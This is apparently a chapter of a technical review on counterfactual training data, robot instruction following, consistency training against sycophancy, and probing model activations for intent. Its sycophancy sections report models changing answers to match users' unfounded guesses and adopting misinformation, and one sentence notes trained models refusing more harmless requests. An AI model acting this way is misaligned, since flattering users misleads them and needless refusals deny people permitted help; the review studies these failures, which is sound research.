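An editor often has to guess something that the text doesn't reveal. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) show in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* how this can spoil edits meant to keep the label. In their example, the task is to predict whether a product review is helpful. Whether the reviewer liked the product should not affect the prediction, so an editor rewrites each review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite.

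In the example, 90% of reviewers are sincere and write in a positive tone about products they like and a negative tone about products they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like. Given a positive review, the editor assumes the reviewer is sincere and writes a negative version, which is correct nine times out of ten. If the reviewer was being sarcastic, the correct counterfactual is a neutral review, but the editor never writes one. A model trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it may still treat neutral ones differently.

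Mouli and colleagues prove that editing a text based on its most likely context never enforces more invariance than considering every possible context, and sometimes enforces less. To address this, they propose giving editors several plausible contexts for each text, either all the likely ones or a random sample drawn in proportion to their probability.

Even when the context is known, it may be unclear how much of a text an edit should change. Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the country is part of the content. If each editor decides this by intuition, it is hard to know what a model trained on the edits will be invariant to.

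### New instructions for old robot data

The edits in all of this work change the text that a model classifies. For a model that follows instructions, it is more direct to keep the situation fixed and change the request. Robot data rarely pair the same situation with different requests. A robot in front of a chest of drawers has usually been told to open a drawer, so a policy can learn to predict the movement from the camera image alone and ignore the words.

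Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add the missing cases without collecting new demonstrations. They start with recordings of robots driving through buildings and parks, and proceed in three steps:

- A simple program cuts each recording into segments such as "turn left" or "go forward".
- At the boundaries between segments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the camera image and suggests something else the robot could have done, such as turning right at an orange table, along with the basic command that this would take.
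- A small policy that understands only the basic commands produces the movement, which becomes an alternative ending to the recording.

The same image now occurs with several instructions, each paired with a different movement. Glossop and colleagues justify this with information theory. Let $o$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ the movement and $\ell^a$ the basic command that describes the movement. The mutual information $I(a; \ell \mid o)$ measures how much the instruction reveals about the movement to someone who already has the image, and it satisfies

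$$I(a; \ell \mid o) \ \ge\ H(\ell^a \mid o) - H(\ell^a \mid \ell, o)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. If every robot at a certain junction turned right, the first entropy is zero and the instruction may add nothing. If the data contain four equally common commands for that junction, the first entropy is 2 bits. If each instruction also fits only one command, the second entropy is zero, so the instruction supplies at least 2 bits that the image does not.

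This quantity measures only dependence, so a dataset that consistently paired "turn left" with right turns would have just as much mutual information. The accuracy of the new labels therefore matters too. Eleven people judged 220 of the counterfactual labels and found about 70% completely right. Many of the errors were endings in which the robot would probably have hit something.

Glossop and colleagues trained one policy on recordings with ordinary descriptions and another on the same data plus 86,000 counterfactual endings. They tested both on a real robot with 27 instructions in three places, including a kitchen and a public park. The counterfactual data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The policy trained without this data drove competently but largely ignored its instructions, so it did well mainly where avoiding collisions was enough, such as when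 driving between two rows of chairs.

A second experiment with a robot arm also showed a gain of 27 points, over 60 trials per policy. Here the new instructions mostly changed where an object should go, such as putting the corn on a plate instead of in a pot. The two policies did about equally well when only one action was sensible. When there were other objects on the table, the ordinary policy often wavered between them, and the policy trained on counterfactual data succeeded twice as often. Since this advantage appeared only when the instructions were needed to choose an action, it is good evidence that the policy trained on counterfactual data makes more use of them.

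The better policy was trained on more data as well as different data, so the extra quantity may account for some of the gain. The experiment had no control with the same number of additional ordinary examples, and that comparison seriously weakened the case for edited sentence pairs. Here, the pattern across scenes makes it unlikely that quantity alone explains the gain.

The alternative endings also stop after eight steps and include no new camera images, so the policy never trains on views from off the recorded path. Glossop and colleagues suggest this as one reason the policy often failed to resume its task after a person walked in front of it. Its success rate in a hallway was 63% without such interruptions and about 40% with them.

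### One scene, several instructions

A fixed scene is also useful for testing. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a policy completes the new task, whereas the wrong-instruction test checks only whether it still completes the old one. The paper provides a simulated benchmark with training data in which every scene has several objects a robot could pick up, and only the instruction determines which one is right.

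The main test of language used 100 scenes with six objects each and five versions of the instruction, all run on π0.5, the strongest of the four trained policies. A policy "reaches" an object when its gripper comes close enough.

| Instruction | What counts as success | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The named object | 74% | 48% |
| Names another object in the scene | The newly named object | 72% | 53% |
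| Says only "object" | Any object | 100% | 66% |
| Empty | Any object | 100% | 64% |
| Names an object that is not there | Any object | 99% | 66% |

Changing the name redirected the robot almost perfectly, since it reached the new target about as often as the old one. This is the sensitivity that paraphrase experiments leave untested. But the policy also grasped something when it had no instruction or an impossible one. It had learned that words determine *which* object to pick up, and not that they determine *whether* to pick one up. Every demonstration in its training data ends with the robot moving an object, so nothing taught it to hold still. (Runs without a valid target lasted longer, so the lifting rates in the last three rows are not comparable with those in the first two.)

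How well the policies followed instructions also depended on the kind of word. When the instruction distinguished objects of the same category by color, size, shape or material, π0.5 reached the right one out of three 81% of the time. When it distinguished two objects by position, as in "left of" or "behind", the four policies reached the right one only 36% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The position tests used a different robot arm, but that is unlikely to explain a result so close to chance. A high score for following object names is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows spatial words.

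Training on these scenes carried over to a real robot. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on either 200 real demonstrations or 200 simulated ones, then tested it on five real objects surrounded by similar ones. It reached the right object in 19 of 50 trials after the real demonstrations and 26 after the simulated ones, but lifted it in 11 trials in both cases. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations and the 200 real ones, it reached the right object in 34 trials and lifted it in 18. The simulated data also contained many more individual objects, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of instructions alone.

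### Instructions that reverse a familiar task

Language models also have habits that a counterfactual instruction can expose. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) altered familiar tasks so that five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. In the simplest version, the standard and counterfactual instructions differ only in the word "correctly" or "incorrectly".

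A model might avoid the right answer because it doesn't know it. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only questions that the model answers correctly under the normal instruction, and measure how often it gives the same answer under the unusual one. If $y$ is the right answer and $\hat y^{s}$ and $\hat y^{ns}$ are the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions, the failure rate is

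$$P(\hat y^{ns} = y \mid \hat y^{s} = y)$$

The table gives this rate, averaged over three wordings, for one dataset of each kind.

| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (reading comprehension) | Report the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
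| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models almost always chose the right option even when told not to. They answered 70% and 81% of the reading questions correctly under the normal instruction, so a standard benchmark would not reveal the problem. The largest model mostly complied, though it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model on this set of arithmetic problems.

A low failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model followed the instruction. A model that picked one of four options at random would fail only 25% of the time, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model. In arithmetic, any number other than the original answer counts as avoiding failure, even if it isn't double that answer. The two smallest models also originally solved fewer than 10% of these 180 problems, so their rates are based on about a dozen cases.

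The models also had to answer without written reasoning. For the first two tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so a model had to find the right answer and reverse it in one step. The models might comply more often if they could work through the request first.

Whether a model complied also depended heavily on how the instruction was phrased. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have followed some wordings far more often than others. This is a failure of both consistency and sensitivity, because the model responds to a changed request only when the change is worded in certain ways.

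### Scoring a response with one constraint removed

Many requests combine several constraints, such as a language, a length and a list of things to avoid. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual instructions to work out which words of a response serve which constraint. The method extends *on-policy distillation*, in which a small student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model scores each token by the probability the teacher assigns to it.

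The teacher scores the same response several times, once with the full set of constraints $C$ and once with each constraint $c_i$ deleted from the instruction. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of the response, the effect of constraint $c_i$ is

$$\delta_i(t) = \log P(y_t \mid C) - \log P(y_t \mid C \setminus \{c_i\})$$

where both probabilities are the teacher's and also depend on the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose a traveller wants directions in French and in under 30 words, and the student begins with "Prenez". The teacher might give this word a probability of 0.6 under the full instruction, 0.01 without the request for French, and 0.6 without the length limit. The effects are then 4.1 for the language and 0 for the length. If the student had begun with "Take", the effect of the language constraint would be strongly negative.

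The method sums the effects, limits the total to between −5 and 5, doubles it, and adds the result to the ordinary reward for agreeing with the teacher. The student always receives the full instruction.

Zheng and colleagues trained two student models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on seven benchmarks that check whether a response meets every constraint. The table shows the average scores.

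| Training | 1.5-billion student | 4-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| With the shortened instructions as extra training data | 47.8% | 62.3% |
| With the effects of removing constraints | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Teacher | 57.8% | 62.8% |

The third and fourth rows use the same shortened instructions in different ways. Using them as additional examples added almost nothing, while using them for comparison on a single response added 2 to 4 points. Huang and colleagues, whose result for edited sentence pairs was disappointing, also added the edits to the training data as separate examples. Counterfactuals may help mostly through comparison with their originals, and ordinary training doesn't make that comparison.

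Zheng and colleagues got most of the gain without treating constraints one by one. When they compared the full instruction against one with no constraints, the smaller student scored 50.5%. When they instead compared each constraint alone against no constraints, it scored 48.7%. How the teacher satisfies one constraint seems to depend on the others, and testing each in isolation loses that information.

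The additional scoring more than quadruples the computation per training step for the smaller student. But on one of the benchmarks, that student needed about one-fifteenth as many steps to match the best result of ordinary distillation, so it used about 30% as much computation in total.

Deleting a constraint shows the student which words make a response French, but not what to do if the traveller asks for Spanish. Because the student never trains on the shortened instructions, the added reward also does not discourage it from writing French when nobody has asked for it. The benchmarks check only constraints that are present, so they would not detect this.

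### What the edits have in common

The methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed, and so in what a model can learn from them.

| Method | What changes | What a model can learn | What the edits leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence pairs and reviews | A few words and the label | Which of those words decide the label | Valid evidence that no editor changed |
| CAST | The instruction and the movement, for one image | That the image alone does not determine the action | What the robot sees after leaving the recorded path |
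| InstructMove | The named object or place in a crowded scene | Which object the words pick out | Requests that call for no action |
| Constraint removal | The presence of one constraint | Which words of a response serve it | Altered constraints, and behavior without them |

None of these methods deliberately varies the wording of the changed request. InstructMove uses fixed sentence patterns such as "grasp the" followed by a description, so a policy could learn to pick out the object's name and still fail when someone phrases the request differently. The Qwen3.5 results suggest this is a real risk, since obedience to a reversed instruction varied so much with its phrasing.

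Paraphrases and counterfactual instructions are easy to combine because responses are usually the hardest part of the data to produce. If a developer writes four different requests for one situation and words each in ten ways, the 40 instructions need only four responses, or four demonstrations for a robot. These examples show the model that its response should change with the request but not with the wording.

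## Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

*Consistency training* can also keep a request as it is and add text that should not affect the answer. For example, a traveller might ask "What is the fastest way to Terminal B?" and add "I think it's the bus." The added sentence is a *cue*, text that suggests an answer without giving evidence for it. Language models often change their answers to fit such guesses, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*. To reduce it, a developer trains the model to respond to the longer message as it does to the question alone.

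Like a consistency penalty, this training needs no correct responses, because its target is whatever the model does with the plain question. But if the model gets the plain question wrong, it learns to make the same mistake when the cue is present.

### Matching answers and matching activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models to ignore irrelevant cues. They call the question without the cue the "clean prompt" and the version with the cue the "wrapped prompt".

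*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, trains the model's output. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then makes that answer more likely after the wrapped prompt. These answers should come from the model about to be trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

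*Activation consistency training* (ACT), their own method, works on the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right\|^2\right]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$, $\theta$ for the model's current parameters and $\theta_0$ for its parameters before training. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. If the cue comes first, these include the whole question. Because the targets come from the original model, giving every prompt the same activations would not minimize this loss.

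Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion and copied in its activations from the same prompts without the suggestion. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. That is probably close to the maximum, because the model gets 39% of the questions wrong even without a suggestion. If those errors are spread evenly across three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time anyway.

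Training achieved less than copying. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points with either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran without written reasoning, gained 3 points from BCT, but its gain from ACT may be due to chance. Accuracy on plain questions rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. Both methods also made models less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests, but sometimes made them refuse more harmless ones.

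BCT and ACT produce similar results but change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced the loss that BCT minimizes.

Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy tests could not detect this, because the user's suggestion was always wrong.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

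Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added the missing test in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. The suggestion was wrong 80% of the time.

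The next table shows how often a wrong cue made the model give the suggested answer on new questions that it answers correctly without a cue. The "other cues" are five types that were not in training, such as a misleading fact or an earlier wrong answer in the conversation.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
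| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the trained cue, but two of the Gemma results are less impressive than they look. After RMCT, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of plain questions, and a model that favors one letter will rarely follow a cue that names another. For BCT, Gupta and colleagues ran a control that trained on the same answers but with no cues in the prompts. The control produced two thirds of BCT's effect on Gemma, so much of that effect came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers. The same control made Llama follow cues more.

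The test of correct cues used questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training, and added a cue naming either the right option or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training when the cue came before the options.

| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
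|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues had predicted in writing that every method would make models follow correct cues less, and this happened in every training run. However, they devised the comparison in the table afterwards.

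This test would be hard for any model, because the model can't answer the questions itself and "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong. Even before training, the models followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones, so training took away little ability to tell good suggestions from bad. But it did remove the benefit of following a user's suggestion when it is right, a loss that matters more if users are often right.

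The loss seen in small models that answer with a single letter also occurred in two larger reasoning models. Tang and Khanna, whose work Gupta and colleagues cite, trained these 32-billion-parameter models on targets equivalent to BCT's, and the models then agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

### The same cue in a different place

During training, the cue always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues then moved the cue and measured what share of the original tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed. These are the results for Llama.

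| Training | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

A negative figure means the model followed wrong cues more often after training than before. On Gemma, the effect also weakened after the options. RMCT's effect seemed to weaken somewhat less there, but this difference disappeared after correcting for its preference for "D".

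Training reduced the effect of cues mainly when they came before the options. Cues near the end of a prompt are stronger to begin with, but that does not explain the difference. Among cues that Llama originally followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after. For cues before the options, most methods worked about as well on wordings absent from training as on familiar kinds.

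The order in which these models process text may partly explain this. A token's activations depend only on the tokens before it. If the cue comes first, training can change how the model processes everything after it, but if the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question without it. ACT and AttCT compare how the model processes the question, and BCT as Gupta and colleagues ran it also trains on the prompt's text. RMCT trains only on the answer, as does a variant of BCT. On Gemma, that variant removed 85% of the effect at the end of the prompt, compared with 18% for ordinary BCT. However, the variant also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Gemma's results with RMCT don't fit this explanation.

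Placing the training cues in all four positions raised BCT's reduction for cues at the end of the prompt to 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, though, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and on both models correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones. The improvement at the end of the prompt is what one would expect from von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem about content and style, which requires every style variable to change in some of the training copies. Position is one of those variables, and a developer who concentrates on wording could easily forget to vary it.

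### The attention heads that carry the cue

An attention head moves information from one token's position to another. In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues found a small circuit of heads through which cues affect the model's answer. Some of these heads take in information from the cue, and others carry its effect to the position where the model answers. If consistency training removed this circuit, any remaining errors would have to arise in some other way.

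The researchers took cases in which a trained model still followed a wrong cue. They replaced the activations of the circuit's heads (seven in Gemma, three in Llama) with their values for the same question without the cue. This restored the right answer in 60% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and method, compared with 82% for the untrained Gemma and 65% for the untrained Llama. Replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers never restored the right answer in more than 12% of cases.

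Most of these errors involved cue types that were not in training, so the old circuit unsurprisingly still produced them. But the same replacement also corrected 72% to 97% of the smaller number of errors that involved the trained cue.

To find the layers responsible for the improvement, Gupta and colleagues also copied a trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. With ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit alone reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Training with these methods therefore seems to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the circuit.

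A circuit that is still in place might become active again after further training. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the consistency-trained models on ordinary instructions for 125 steps, all of them followed cues more often. The original models also followed cues more often after this fine-tuning, so there is little sign that the effect of consistency training is especially fragile.

### Why ignoring the cue minimizes the loss

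All four objectives treat correct and wrong cues alike because none of them takes the right answer into account. Write $p_0(a \mid q)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $a$ to the plain question $q$, and $f(a \mid q, c)$ for the trained model's probability when cue $c$ is present. BCT draws its targets from $p_0$ whatever the cue is, so the expected loss on the answer is

$$-\sum_a p_0(a \mid q)\,\ln f(a \mid q, c)$$

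This loss is lowest when $f(a \mid q, c) = p_0(a \mid q)$ for every cue, so the cue has no effect. ACT and AttCT have zero loss when the cue leaves the activations or attention patterns unchanged. RMCT's reward stops favoring any change once the suggested answer is equally common with and without the cue.

Including some correct cues in the training data doesn't change this. In 239 of Gupta and colleagues' training questions, the cue suggested the right answer. For 144 of these, Gemma gave a different answer when asked without the cue, so BCT trained it to reject a correct suggestion.

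Suppose the airport's model gives the train a probability of 60% and the bus 40%. A traveller writes "I think it's the bus", and travellers' guesses between the two are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the bus should rise to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.73$$

Consistency training keeps it at 0.4. That would be correct only if travellers' guesses were right half the time, and so carried no information.

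The same applies to paraphrase training, even though the developer rather than the model supplies the responses. A model learns to ignore whatever varies between the paraphrases. If they add or drop a remark about a boarding flight at random, the model will disregard the remark even where hurried travellers need different directions. The model adopts the developer's judgment of what is irrelevant, and the loss cannot correct that judgment if it is wrong. Tests that rely on the same judgment won't reveal the mistake either, just as tests with only wrong suggestions did not reveal that models had stopped following correct ones.

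### Accepting valid corrections

An obvious remedy is to make the targets depend on whether the cue is right. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of this with BCT. One shifted the model's own answers towards the cue by Bayes' rule, as in the example above. The other used the known right answers to correct the model's wrong answers when the cue was right, and dropped those wrong answers when the cue was wrong. Neither version taught the models to follow mainly the correct cues. On Gemma, the version with right answers reduced how often the model followed correct cues by 24 percentage points and wrong cues by 23. Ordinary BCT reduced these rates by 38 and 30 points, so using the right answers mainly weakened the training.

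In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. Their cues, such as a claim that 90% of people choose a certain option, pointed to the correct answer half the time. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for following a cue to a wrong one. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on subjects it was not trained on.

| | No cue | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
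|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| After training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

After training, a correct cue still raised accuracy by about 7 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 1 point instead of 7. This pattern is desirable, but it did not appear on new questions from the training subjects, where correct cues lowered accuracy by 2.5 points after training and wrong ones lowered it by 12. Wang and colleagues deliberately made the cue uninformative, so the best policy is still to ignore it. But the balance between correct and wrong cues matters. When they trained only on wrong cues, the share of answers that stayed the same after a correct cue fell from 90% to 71%, apparently because the model had learned to avoid whatever option the cue named.

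Models can also be trained both to resist bad suggestions and to accept good ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) generated debates between two models about trivia questions, then trained models to prefer replies that led to more correct answers later in the debate. Some training sets contained only cases where the model should resist, some only cases where it should accept, and some an equal mix.

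Before training, Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation in 61% of test cases. This fell to 15% after training only to resist suggestions and 23% after balanced training to both resist and accept them, but rose to 86% after training only to accept them. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad suggestions, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%, while one-sided training made models worse at the skill it left out. Models with balanced training tended to switch to a proposed answer when they gave it a high probability and their own answer a low one. This is a sensible way to judge a suggestion that comes without evidence, but it works only if the model already has some idea of the answer.

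Training a model against sycophancy can also make it ignore evidence that comes with a suggestion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user merely objected. In a fact-checking task, this made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 points less often, but it also made the model 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a passage containing the evidence. The trade-off is common but not inevitable, since the same model improved in both respects on questions about little-known people and things. Ma and colleagues also trained the models both to resist mere objections and to accept evidence, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two skills still did not improve together.

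Newer models show a similar connection between resisting users and resisting reliable sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by either a user or an apparently reliable source. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions to resist users lowered both rates, even though they did not mention other sources.

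Shapira and colleagues also set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophancy in two small open models. This made the models less responsive to reliable sources too, including when those sources were right. They argue that someone has to decide explicitly how much a user's word should count, and that the answer depends on the system's role and the stakes.

Developers can put part of that decision into the training data. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, first trained Qwen2.5-7B on preferences that did not depend on how reliable a source was. As they gave more weight to examples of accepting corrections, the model went from accepting 0% of reliable corrections to accepting 97%, but it also went from rejecting 85% of worthless corrections to rejecting 0%. Before training, it had accepted 67% of reliable corrections and rejected 52% of worthless ones, so it could already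 tell them apart to some extent.

They then wrote examples in which the source states its probability $r$ of being right. If the model's confidence in its answer is $p$ and the source contradicts it, Bayes' rule favors switching when $r > p$. In the airport example, 0.8 is greater than 0.6, so the model should switch to the bus. Training on preferences between right and wrong decisions raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while fine-tuning the model to imitate the right decisions resulted in only 50%. Gupta and colleagues' two corrected versions of BCT also relied on imitation. This may be one reason they failed, although their cues gave no indication of reliability.

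Yang and Yeung's model was less accurate (66%) with reliability values absent from training. It also relied on the source's own claim about its reliability, even when a separate record contradicted that claim.

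## Whether internal representations track intent

Most of the tests so far measure only a model's behavior. Researchers can also examine its activations to see whether they carry information about intent. Even if they do, the model may not use that information to choose its response, and if it does, paraphrase training may not be the reason.

The airport regression shows why each of these claims needs its own evidence. The model had access to the meaning feature from the start but relied mainly on style until training on paraphrases removed the shortcut. A search inside the model would have found the meaning feature equally well before and after that training, although the model's behavior changed completely.

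### Reading intent with a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one token and layer, a linear probe for two possible intents computes

$$P(\text{first intent}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and $b$, and the model itself stays the same.

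A probe can easily reach high accuracy even if the model doesn't represent intent. The list $h$ usually contains thousands of numbers, and a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can fit almost any labels, including random ones. The probe may also detect a word that is correlated with the intent instead of the intent itself.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, guarded against both problems. In each of 120 messages, someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or a critical evaluation. The two messages about each object differ only in their openings and end with exactly the same sentences. For example, the sender might open by saying they are proud of the work or by asking for bluntness about its flaws. Kwon wrote eight openings for each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth, so the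 test always used phrasings absent from training.

The probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. It also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters. A classifier that only counted words got 48% of the test messages right, no better than guessing. The best probe Kwon trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 61%.

When Kwon dropped the held-out phrasings and allowed the label to be predicted from the openings, the probe's accuracy was 100% even at layer 6. Perfect accuracy in an early layer can therefore indicate that the probe is detecting wording.

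The probes also worked when the sender never stated the intent. Someone who mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, and someone who plans to put it in a portfolio probably wants criticism. Probes told such messages apart with 87% to 95% accuracy, compared with 65% for counting words. When the two intents were wanting support and wanting help with a problem, accuracy was 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for counting words.

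This is good evidence that the models represent something more general than particular words, but the study is small and its intents are narrow. Nearly all the messages came from templates. Counting words is also a weak baseline, since it treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as unrelated. A classifier that averaged standard word embeddings would be harder to beat.

A probe that works on held-out phrasings may still rely on a shortcut. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how often "apple" appears in a list. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" when there were ten apples, although a probe could recover the right number almost perfectly from the first layer onward. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count but fails to output it. But each additional apple also made the prompt longer, so the probe may have measured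 length instead. Testing it on lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would show which it measured.

### Editing activations to see what matters

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by copying activations between prompts, a method called *activation patching*. Gupta and colleagues used it to trace the effect of cues.

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used this method on three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, a prompt lists "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron" and asks for the fruit. A counterfactual version asks for the metal. They ran the model on the first prompt but, at one layer, replaced the activations at the word "fruit" in the question with those at "metal" in the counterfactual question. If the answer changed from "mango" to "iron", the later layers must have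 relied on the activations at that word.

In the early layers, the replacement usually changed the answer. At a certain depth, which varied with the task and model, its effect fell to nearly zero. Replacing the activations at words that were the same in both prompts never changed the answer. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the drop as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. But the drop shows only that, from that depth on, the answer no longer depends on the activations at that word, perhaps because the model has copied the information elsewhere. Shortly after the drop, replacing the activations at the prompt's last token began to change the answer, which fits this explanation.

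The point came at about the same depth when the task had two steps, such as finding the fruit and then giving its first letter. All of these tasks have very simple instructions and one-word answers, so the result may not hold for longer requests.

Wording seems to matter less in deeper layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) tests whether the change a reworded prompt causes in a model's activations also describes the change caused by the original prompt. The paper reports that it does so mainly in the deeper layers of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked two models in three ways whether statements were true. In Gemma 2 2B, the phrasing affected how well a probe could predict the answers, mostly in the early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the phrasing made little difference at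 any depth.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use attention heads to explain why some equivalent prompts fail even if they lead to similar internal states. They translated the output of each head in Llama 3.1 8B into the words it makes more likely. For a question about Japan's capital, some heads produced words like "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. On average, 73% of these task heads were the same whether the prompt stated the task as an instruction or gave examples of it. This figure depends on a loose criterion, since a head counted if one of its top ten words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts.

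Failed prompts activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones corrected some of the answers. In a related test, outputs from five wordings of the same instruction had similar effects, while outputs from a different task did not work. A poor wording may therefore trigger the right task too weakly. But the heads explain only part of the behavior, since activating them recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

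### Intent that the model encodes but does not follow

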